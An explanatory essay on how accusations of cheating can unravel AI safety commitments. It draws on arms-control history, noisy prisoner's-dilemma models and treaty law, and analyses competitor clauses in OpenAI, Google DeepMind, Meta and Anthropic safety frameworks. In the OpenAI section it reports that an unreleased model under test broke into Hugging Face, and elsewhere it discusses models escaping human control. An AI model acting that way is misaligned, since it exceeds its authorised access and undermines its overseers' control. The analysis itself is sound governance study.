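# How mutual accusations of noncompliance unravel AI safety commitments

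## How an accusation of cheating can end an agreement

AI safety commitments are promises by companies or governments to limit how they develop or use artificial intelligence, for example by testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it or keeping training runs below a certain size. Most concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Restraint takes time and money, and a party that holds back alone may fall behind its rivals, so many of these promises depend, openly or tacitly, on rivals keeping similar ones. An accusation of cheating can therefore end an agreement. A party that believes another has broken the rule has a reason to stop keeping it, and once it stops, the other party has the same reason.

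Suppose two companies, A and B, agree not to train any model above a certain size until outside testers have examined the previous one. A learns from electricity figures and a former employee that B's largest data centre has run at full load for six weeks, and accuses B of training a forbidden model. B replies that it was serving customers, and accuses A of splitting one large training run into two smaller ones to stay under the limit. A denies it. A then starts a large run without the tests, citing B's conduct, and a week later B does the same, citing A's conduct. Both companies may have kept the rule until then, or both may have broken it. The United States and Russia went through a similar sequence over the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles.

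How a dispute over cheating unfolds depends on what the rule required, who held the evidence, who judged it and what response the rule allowed. It also matters whether the accusation caused the agreement to end or was only an excuse for ending it.

### Who can enforce a promise

The least binding kind of commitment is a company's own published policy. In AI this is usually a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The company writes the framework, interprets it and can rewrite it. Critics can embarrass the company, employees can resign, and a court may get involved if the company misled its customers or investors, but a rival has no standing to demand that the company follow its framework. Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which makes the company's obligations depend on what rivals do, and the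 company also decides whether a rival has met the condition.

In a joint voluntary pledge, several companies or governments sign the same text. Any signatory can then accuse another of breaking the pledge, but none can force another to comply. Apart from publicity, the only penalty a signatory can impose is to stop complying itself.

A statute works differently, because each company owes its duty to the state, not to its competitors. A regulator investigates, a court decides, and a company that loses pays a penalty. It ordinarily cannot defend itself by showing that a competitor broke the law too. B's violation therefore gives A no legal excuse to commit its own, which keeps one breach from leading to the next.

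Treaties are legally binding, like statutes, but their enforcement is closer to that of a voluntary pledge. An international court can hear a case only if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction, and any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto action there. A state injured by a breach therefore usually has to respond itself.

### What the parties disagree about

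A compliance dispute is a disagreement over whether a party has broken a commitment. It can be about the facts, such as whether B's data centre was training a model or serving customers, or about the meaning of the rule, such as whether two half-sized training runs count as one large run. The game theorist Barry O'Neill made this distinction in a study of arms control, *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (1991). He used "ambiguity" only for uncertainty about the facts and distinguished it from "semantic fuzziness in the treaty language". Better evidence helps settle a dispute about facts, but it cannot settle one about meaning, which needs an amendment or an interpreter whom both sides accept.

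Disputes about facts are harder to settle when one side owns the evidence. In arms control, much of the evidence comes from national technical means, which are a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites, that it uses without the other side's help. A declassified paper from the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, traces the phrase to "existing means of detection", used in the 1961 talks on banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Soviet negotiators contributed the word "technical", which, the paper remarks, "could mean so little or so much". These tools spare the parties from having to admit inspectors. But a state that bases an accusation on satellite images may be unwilling to publish its best ones for fear of revealing how much it can see. The accused then denies everything, and other states have to decide whether to believe the accuser without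 seeing its best evidence.

In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, in what became known as the "Yellow Rain" affair. Roberts (2001) writes in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that Washington's failure to make its case persuaded many of its friends that it could not keep the evidence straight. Roberts also suspected that some governments found it more convenient to argue about evidence than to commit to penalties.

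Even with the same evidence in front of them, two honest observers can reach opposite conclusions. O'Neill explains why with elementary probability. Let *p* be the observer's estimate, before seeing the evidence, that the other side would cheat. Let *h* be the probability of seeing this evidence if the other side has cheated, and *f* the probability of seeing it if the other side is innocent. After seeing it, the observer should put the probability of a violation at

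*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If evidence is four times as likely under guilt as under innocence, an observer who began with a 10 per cent suspicion of cheating ends at about 31 per cent, while one who began at 60 per cent ends at about 86 per cent. Neither has made a mistake; they started with different suspicions because they had different experience of the other party. A dispute of this kind can therefore go on indefinitely even if everyone involved is sincere.

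Improving verification, the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party is keeping a commitment, does not always make an alarm more conclusive. If B knows that A's monitoring has improved, B is less likely to risk cheating, and A knows this. An alarm from the better system is stronger evidence, but A had less reason to expect cheating in the first place. As an illustration, suppose A initially puts the chance of cheating at 60 per cent, and an alarm from the cruder system is four times as likely if B is cheating as if it is not. An alarm then raises A's estimate to 86 per cent. If the better system raises that ratio to ten but lowers A's initial estimate to 10 per cent, an alarm leaves A at 53 per cent. O'Neill concludes that a government can sensibly prefer the system that leaves it less certain, because that system deters more.

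The decision to accuse also depends on what the accuser stands to gain or lose. A government that sees little benefit in a treaty and great danger in an unanswered violation will accuse on weaker evidence, without being dishonest. There is therefore no sharp line between a sincere accusation and a pretext, which a government uses to blame the other side for ending an agreement it already wanted to leave. The charge may be true even when it is a pretext, since a real violation serves the purpose better than an invented one. The wording of an accusation rarely shows which kind it is. It is more useful to check whether the accuser had started preparing the forbidden activity before it found the evidence, and whether it named a step the other side could take to clear itself.

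### Iklé's question

In January 1961, while governments were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests, the strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. The article grew out of a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960), as the memorandum was called, argued that the risk of being found out does not deter a violator who expects to come out ahead anyway. Deterrence depends on what happens after detection. According to the article, as quoted by Roberts, a state thinking of cheating will go ahead if it believes it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

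Iklé found most of the possible reactions to a violation weak. International condemnation fades quickly. Economic and political sanctions are hard to sustain because the injured government soon has other policies it does not want to endanger over a violation that has already happened. He divided the remaining option, military measures, into restorative and punitive ones. Restorative measures bring back the situation that would have existed without the agreement. If one side has tested in secret, for example, the other resumes testing. Such measures are a weak deterrent because the cheat gains if nobody notices and loses nothing if somebody does, an attitude Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". With punitive measures, the injured state abandons negotiated restraint and rearms beyond what it would have done without the treaty, so that the violator ends up worse off than if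 it had never cheated. For the threat to be credible, the injured state must show that it will accept a "double sacrifice", the expense of the arms and the added danger of the competition.

He was pessimistic about whether democracies would do this. Forty years later, Roberts thought the tools had improved, with specialised treaty bodies and more careful sanctions, but that multilateral treaties had brought a new difficulty, because members tend not to act on cheating that does not endanger them. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a later attempt by the National Institute for Public Policy to answer the question, compares the responses to four violators, from Germany under the Treaty of Versailles to North Korea. It lists possible responses ranging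 from doing nothing to military action, including renegotiation, economic sanctions and a "retaliatory breach" of some other arms control limit.

Iklé's argument holds for actual violations. But a party that always responds will also respond to false alarms, in which evidence seems to show a violation that did not occur. Game theorists have worked out the harm this does.

### Tit-for-tat when the players misread each other

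The usual model for this kind of restraint is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate (keep the rule) or defect (break it) without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below are the ones the political scientist Robert Axelrod used, with A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

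In a single encounter, defecting gives a player 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. So both defect and get 1, although both could have had 3. Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile, because a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later. In the 1980s Axelrod ran two computer tournaments in which programs played the repeated game against one another. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the second. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won both times. It cooperates first and then copies the other side's last observed move.

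Axelrod's programs had perfect information about each other's moves, but tit-for-tat is vulnerable when players occasionally mistake cooperation for defection or the reverse. The table shows how two such mistakes affect play between two tit-for-tat players.

| Round | A | B | Payoffs | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 | A misreads B's move as a defection |
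| 2 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 | |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 | |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 | |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 | B misreads A's move as a defection |
| 6 | defects | defects | 1, 1 | |

After the first mistake, the players take turns punishing each other, each responding to what looks like the other's aggression. Without another mistake, this would continue forever. The second mistake in the table locks both into defection. If B had instead mistaken A's defection for cooperation in round 4, both would have returned to cooperating. Over a long game in which both kinds of mistake are equally common, each of the four possible combinations of moves occurs a quarter of the time. Each player therefore cooperates in half the rounds and earns an average of (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25 a round instead of 3.

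Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat does drastically worse in the long run even when mistakes are arbitrarily rare. If each player misreads one move in a hundred, the first mistake comes after about fifty rounds on average. At a lower error rate, the first mistake comes later, but so does the mistake that might end the quarrel, and the long-run average payoff stays at 2.25.

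The average payoff does change with the balance between the two kinds of mistake. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) gives formulas in which the share of rounds in which each player cooperates equals the rate of missed violations divided by the sum of that rate and the rate of false alarms. If false alarms are three times as common as missed violations, the players cooperate in a quarter of rounds and their average payoff falls to about 1.69. If they never miss a violation but occasionally raise a false alarm, cooperation dies out and they earn 1, the same as with no agreement. The balance depends on how much evidence an inspector requires. An inspector who calls every faint trace a violation will catch every cheat, as O'Neill points out, but will also accuse every innocent party. Two strict reciprocators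 do worst under this standard, because it produces false alarms and no missed violations.

The players in this model cannot talk, ask for an explanation or let anyone in to look. The figures describe reciprocity left to itself.

### Forgiveness and contrition

The simplest repair is to forgive some defections. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other side cooperates, and it also cooperates after a fixed fraction of defections. Molander found that some unconditional generosity restores most of what noise destroys. His formula, as Núñez Rodríguez and Neves give it, sets the fraction at one in three for the payoffs used here.

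The figure is the most a player can forgive before a calculating opponent gains by exploiting it. An opponent who defects once and then returns to cooperating gains 2 in the first round (5 instead of 3) and loses 3 in the next (0 instead of 3) unless the generous player forgives. If the generous player forgives a fraction *q* of the time, the expected loss is 3(1 − *q*), which exceeds the gain of 2 only while *q* is below one third. At that level, a false alarm leads on average to two further defections before one player forgives. With one misreading in a hundred, two generous players cooperate in about 98 per cent of rounds and earn about 2.98 each per round.

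Others reached the same conclusion by experiment. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund started with 99 random strategies, each with its own probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated and after its partner defected, and added a slightly error-prone tit-for-tat. Successful strategies then grew in number at the expense of the rest. According to Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, the strategy nearest to constant defection at first seemed likely to wipe out the others. Tit-for-tat rose once the strategies that the defector exploited had become scarce. Much later, a strategy that always returned cooperation and forgave about a third of defections replaced tit-for-tat. Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, cites the same result as a correction to tit-for-tat's reputation for robustness. Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991), in *When in Doubt*, ran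 a tournament modeled on Axelrod's, with noise added. Tit-for-tat did rather poorly, and most of the programs that did well cooperated more than their partners did.

Forgiving defections hurts the forgiving side when the other side really is cheating. Against a partner who forgives one defection in three, a player who always defects earns 2.33 a round, and the partner earns 0.67. The partner would have done better, at 1 a round, with no agreement at all. A cheat that cares about its own total has no reason to exploit the partner this way, because it would have earned 3 by cooperating, and so Molander could say that generosity involves no risk of exploitation. But a cheat that wants to get ahead of its rival will like the gap between 2.33 and 0.67. The parties in arms races, and perhaps in commercial races, often watch that gap.

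Predictable forgiveness is worse because an opponent can exploit it. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a variant called tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. An opponent who notices this can defect every second round without triggering retaliation, scoring an average of 4 while the player using tit for two tats scores 1.5. Timmermans (2021) compared several such rules in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise* and found that the trade-off is general. The strategies that cope best with noise forgive the most, which makes them easier to exploit.

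Contrite tit-for-tat avoids much of this by keeping track of who is in the wrong. If A defects by accident when B has done nothing to deserve it, A loses its good standing. B may then defect once in reply without losing its own standing, and A accepts the punishment and keeps cooperating because it knows it was at fault. By the third round both are cooperating again. A constant cheat gains nothing from a contrite opponent after the first round, since the opponent answers every unprovoked defection by defecting. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generosity worked very well against players who had not adapted to noise, and that contrition restored cooperation even faster among players who had.

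However, contrition depends on a player knowing that it made a mistake, which is a serious limitation in disputes over AI. Wu and Axelrod studied slips in carrying out a decision, which a player can recognize as its own, whereas a player who misreads the other side does not know it has erred. In the table above, A believes in round 2 that it is justly answering a defection, while B sees an unprovoked attack, so neither sees anything to be contrite about. Contrition can end a quarrel over a misreading only if both sides come to agree on what happened. If they distrust each other's evidence, they may need a neutral fact-finder, a body outside the parties' control that collects or assesses evidence of a violation.

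### What treaty law allows

International law's central rule on how to answer a breach is Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how states make, interpret and end treaties. It lets the other parties suspend or end a treaty after a material breach, which is either a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not permit or a breach of a provision that the treaty needs in order to achieve its "object or purpose". The second test depends on the importance of the provision, so a modest violation of a central rule may qualify. The final text did not remove a difficulty that Ceylon raised in 1967, while governments were still debating the draft. The Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO) recorded Ceylon's objection that it would often be difficult to tell whether a breach was material.

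If one state commits a material breach of a two-party treaty, the other can invoke it as a ground for ending the treaty or suspending all or part of it. The options are narrower when a treaty has more parties. The other parties can end or suspend the treaty if they agree unanimously. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any innocent party can also suspend its own performance if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". This last provision fits arms agreements, where each state's restraint makes sense only if the others hold back too. It would probably also cover a treaty limiting the training of AI models, so a single serious violation could allow every other party to suspend its obligations.

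Under the convention, a state that wants to end or suspend a treaty over a breach must notify the other parties in writing, give its reasons, and normally wait at least three months. If anyone objects, the parties have to look for a peaceful settlement, and after twelve months without one, any of them can start conciliation through the United Nations. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, the 1966 text on which the convention was based, explains that the procedure is meant to stop individual states from ending treaties by "arbitrary determination", which had happened "not infrequently in the past". But conciliators can only make recommendations, so unless the parties have accepted a court or an arbitrator, nobody with binding authority decides whether the breach took place. The United States has also signed the convention without ratifying it.

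Two lesser provisions make mutual accusation more likely. Under Article 45, a state loses the right to invoke a breach if it knew the facts and accepted by its conduct that the treaty continued. A government that overlooks a violation, as a generous tit-for-tat player would, may lose this right, so its lawyers have reason to put the complaint on record. Under Article 65, a state that has made no complaint may still raise one in reply to another party's accusation that it violated the treaty.

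Often a state needs none of this, because the treaty has a withdrawal clause. The International Law Commission found that these clauses varied widely, but many set an initial term of five or ten years, after which any party could leave on six or twelve months' notice. If a treaty has no such clause, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and requires a year's notice. Arms control treaties typically let a party leave once it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party has to describe the events, but it does not have to prove that anyone broke a rule. A withdrawal clause is therefore the easiest way out for a government with a pretext, and also for one with a real grievance and evidence that it cannot publish.

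A state that wants to save the agreement can turn to countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts taken in proportionate response to another state's breach to bring it back into compliance. The treaty stays in force while the injured state temporarily withholds some of its own performance. In its commentary on *Countermeasures*, the International Law Commission sets conditions similar to the repairs to tit-for-tat. The injured state must first demand that the other comply, and must offer to negotiate. Its measures must be reversible as far as possible, and they must end once the violation has ended and the violator has made reparation. They may not serve as punishment, although Iklé thought that only punishment would deter. A state can still build up arms that no treaty forbids, since an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation is lawful, but it cannot break a treaty limit merely to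 punish the violator.

The injured state decides for itself when to begin countermeasures. The commission concedes that countermeasures are "liable to abuse", and its main safeguard is a warning that a state relying on its own assessment "acts at its peril". If the accusation turns out to be wrong, the response was itself a violation. The warning works as a deterrent only if somebody eventually rules on the matter.

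Proportionality is supposed to limit how severely a state responds to a breach. The United Nations' commentary *Article 51. Proportionality* describes two cases that show how much latitude the standard leaves. In the first, France refused to let an American airline change to a different aircraft in London on its way from the west coast of the United States, and the United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. In 1978, the arbitrators found this more severe response not "clearly disproportionate", but admitted that they were judging by "a very approximative appreciation". In the second, Hungary abandoned its part of a joint system of dams on the Danube, in breach of a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia, and Czechoslovakia diverted the river. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that Hungary had no justification for its breach, but that the diversion was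 still unlawful because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource. The court also held that the treaty survived, although both sides had broken it. The ruling came years after the diversion, by which time Czechoslovakia had split in two and Slovakia received the judgment.

States can agree to give up this power to judge violations for themselves, as they have in trade. A member of the World Trade Organization that believes another has broken the rules must take the complaint to a panel, win, and obtain authorisation before retaliating.

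## Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Competitor clauses, which leave each company to judge its rivals, are common. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the London research nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counted thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) measured risk against competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. The rival being judged usually holds the best evidence but has no right to be heard.

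Some clauses let a company match downward, meaning it may weaken its safeguards if a rival's are weak. Others require it to match upward, meaning it must strengthen its safeguards, or wait until it can, if rivals' are strong. OpenAI has the most detailed clause allowing it to match downward. Anthropic had a similar clause until February 2026, when it adopted a duty to match upward.

### OpenAI's permission to lower its safeguards

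OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier to follow, and it needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and it needs safeguards during development.

The competitor clause concerns a rival that develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires for that type of capability, but only if it

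- can "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done,
- judges that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- acknowledges the adjustment publicly, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause could lead to that, but OpenAI would still need better safeguards than the rival. The clause sets no minimum margin, so a slight advantage over a careless rival would be enough. OpenAI's post announcing the change, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only rivals that release a dangerous system. The framework itself also covers rivals that merely develop one, which is much harder for an outsider to confirm.

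OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, and the company's leadership decides. The group can also take rivals into account without using the competitor clause. When it judges whether a release has sufficient safeguards, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", which it assesses from rivals' released models and public evidence about their safeguards. The clause's four conditions do not apply to this step. Weak safeguards at rival companies could therefore lower the standard in an ordinary review without OpenAI having to announce an adjustment.

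The clause appears to have still been in force in September 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. At the same time, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. Unlike the voluntary Preparedness Framework, this document has a deployment rule with no exception for rivals' conduct. If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards.

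In August, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, traced the decision to two events. An unreleased OpenAI model under test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a forthcoming model called Astra seemed to have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), did not mention the competitor clause. In it, OpenAI also reported that it had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run, without making either step conditional on what rivals did. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as Critical and still cited the April 2025 framework.

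### Comparisons built into Google DeepMind's and Meta's rules

In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Williams and colleagues record that it removed that sentence in September 2025. The September text kept the reasoning, describing some safeguards as much less valuable to society unless the whole industry applies them. It also allows Google DeepMind to adjust the recommended security for a model whose capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

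Under Meta's framework of February 2025, competitors can affect whether a model counts as dangerous in the first place. A model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose a rival has already released a model that can help a small group make a biological weapon. Meta could then conclude that its own equally capable model falls below the threshold, because the catastrophe could happen without it. Meta would not have to lower any safeguard, because the threshold's requirements would never have applied. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies this definition in practice. They also pointed out that Meta weighs benefits when deciding how to release a model that falls below the threshold, which may lead it to accept weaker safeguards. Other companies, they added, may then judge their own models against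 Meta's.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards for the next level in place in time.

The promise had an exception from the start, which was narrow at first. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI could help prevent it. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with government authorities.

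In October 2024 Anthropic greatly widened the exception. It could now lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that the additional risk from its own models "would be small". It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the United States government to regulate. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were therefore conditional in principle. But the exception was in a footnote, many readers thought the commitment to pause was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

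Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic still commits to maintaining its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, whatever rivals do. These protections include filters on dangerous requests and controls on access. Stronger measures, such as security that could withstand well-resourced state attackers, became recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

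Anthropic mainly argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It said that if one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not really help anyone and that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

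Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, and it did not accuse any rival of causing the change. Its expectation that others would not hold back was enough for it to end the promise, so better evidence about what rivals had already done would not have kept the promise in place.

The change also reversed the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not have similar ones. Under the new policy, it begins with weaker requirements and must go further only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. If Anthropic knows nothing about its rivals, only the old policy requires the strong safeguards.

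Williams and Freund, who also work at GovAI, disliked the new policy at first but later came to view it more favourably. They had worried most about losing the pause, which would have credibly signalled danger and might have moved governments to act. A report that admits an unacceptable risk while defending deployment will not have the same effect. Companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's might also weaken their promises without copying its new risk reports. And if the problem is collective, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation than it has.

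Williams and Freund defend Anthropic by comparing three options. The company could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have tempted it to call its added risk small even when it was not. They prefer that it drop the promise openly, which was the third option. This is a good argument for candour, but it does not show that Anthropic had to make so few unconditional promises. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that it could have guaranteed a minimum investment in safety, or required board approval before deploying models above a certain level of capability.

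### The three conditions in Appendix A

Version 3.0 replaced the old exception with an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The appendix describes three scenarios, two of which apply only to "highly capable" models. Version 3.0 defined these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

In the first scenario, Anthropic has a clear lead. It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a long enough delay would end it by letting competitors catch up.

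In the second scenario, competitors have highly capable models or soon will, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and delay its own work until it can.

In the third scenario, a competitor has introduced a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to match it, but does not have to delay anything.

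Neither of the two duties to delay applies if one competitor has a highly capable model and poor safeguards, however careful the others are. Anthropic then has no clear lead, and it cannot say that all its competitors are safe. If Anthropic had four rivals with highly capable models, and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four met it would be only about 41 per cent.

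Uncertainty about rivals also has opposite effects under the two companies' clauses. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only after confirming that a rival's are weak, so its requirements stay in place if the evidence is unclear. Anthropic doesn't have to delay unless it has strong evidence that its rivals' safeguards are good, so unclear evidence means no required delay. According to the appendix, Anthropic will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

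Later versions left the three scenarios unchanged. Version 3.1, in April 2026, made clear that Anthropic may also pause in circumstances the appendix does not cover. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

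The most important change for the appendix is to the definition of "highly capable", which determines when the duties to delay can apply. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, a model can qualify if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. If the overall pace is steady or slowing, the threshold is not met merely because AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic could therefore rely heavily on AI in its research without triggering either duty.

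Anthropic has not entirely stopped comparing itself with weaker rivals. It may still justify going ahead partly because other companies' systems pose similar dangers anyway. If it does so while the risk across the industry is high, it must report what it knows about competitors, how the comparison affected its judgement, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

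| Policy | Situation | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but must stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with similar capabilities have weaker security | May adjust its recommended security |
| Meta, February 2025 | Other models already make the catastrophe possible | May conclude that its own model is below the critical threshold |
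| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Might lower its safeguards |
| Anthropic, from February 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all relevant rivals have strong safeguards | Must delay until its own safeguards are strong enough |

### When weaker safeguards add no risk

The provisions that let a company lower its safeguards to match a rival's all rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. The baseline might be a world without the model, or the models available in 2023. Williams and colleagues think such comparisons are generally sensible, but they object to using a competitor's current model as the baseline, because the standard then falls whenever the competitor's does. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

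The argument for weakening safeguards against deliberate misuse to match a rival's is that a terrorist refused by one company can get the same help from another. This is true only if the terrorist knows the other model will help, can switch to it easily, and would gain nothing more from using both models than from using one. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, because models with different strengths can do more harm together.

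The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a model gives bad medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, so a second careless company adds new victims. A second careless company also raises the risk of loss of control. If each of two models independently has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 per cent, and if both escape they might do further harm together.

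Even where the conditions hold, a company has to find out how dangerous a rival's model is and how well the rival protects it. Companies struggle to do this for their own models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while still unsure whether the model needed them. A rival's published test results may be incomplete, exaggerated or impossible to compare. Rivals also keep some safeguards secret, and an outsider who tests a model may not detect all the others. Competitive pressure makes companies more likely to underrate rivals' safeguards than to overrate them, because a low rating can justify releasing a model sooner. Joint testing, which OpenAI and Anthropic have tried, could correct some of these mistakes.

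### One mistake among three companies

Suppose companies A, B and C have equally capable models, and each lets through 10 of every 1,000 requests for help with a biological weapon. All three have a clause like OpenAI's. C does much of its screening by checking who its customers are. B's testers use an account that has passed those checks, find that C's model answers readily, and estimate that C lets through 100 requests in 1,000. B decides that its own strict safeguards achieve little and relaxes them so that they let through 80, still fewer than its estimate for C. B announces the change, and the others respond. The table assumes that each company receives 1,000 such requests.

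| Step | A | B | C | Total let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mistake | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| B misjudges C and relaxes its safeguards | 10 | 80 | 10 | 100 |
| A responds to B | 70 | 80 | 10 | 160 |
| C responds to B | 70 | 80 | 70 | 220 |

Only B misjudged a rival. A and C judged B's new safeguards correctly, and both stayed more protective than B. As with a misread move in tit-for-tat, a false alarm has lowered standards. But tit-for-tat players return to cooperation every other round, whereas OpenAI's clause doesn't require the company to restore its old safeguards once a rival improves.

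Two of OpenAI's conditions could have stopped the sequence. A and C might have concluded that relaxing their safeguards would meaningfully increase the overall risk. Because B had to announce its decision, C could have objected, but it would have had to prove that its screening worked, perhaps by revealing details that would help people evade it.

Williams and colleagues call this a "race to the bottom", in which every company lowers its standards to match a single defector, real or imagined. They also describe a slower "boiling frog" version that needs no defector, in which companies take turns making changes that they consider too small to matter. If each change raises the total risk by 5 per cent, twelve changes raise it by about 80 per cent.

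A duty to match upward can unravel too. Suppose instead that the three companies have a clause like Anthropic's second scenario and have all delayed their models until they let through only 10 requests in 1,000. Their unconditional promises allow up to 50. When B wrongly judges C's safeguards to be weaker, it no longer has strong evidence that all its rivals are safe, so its duty to match them lapses and it relaxes to 50. A and C can now see that B's safeguards are weaker, so their duties lapse as well. The combined total rises from 30 to 150. The decline stops there because the unconditional promises do not depend on what anyone believes about a rival. Under a permission to match downward, another mistaken estimate could lower the standard again.

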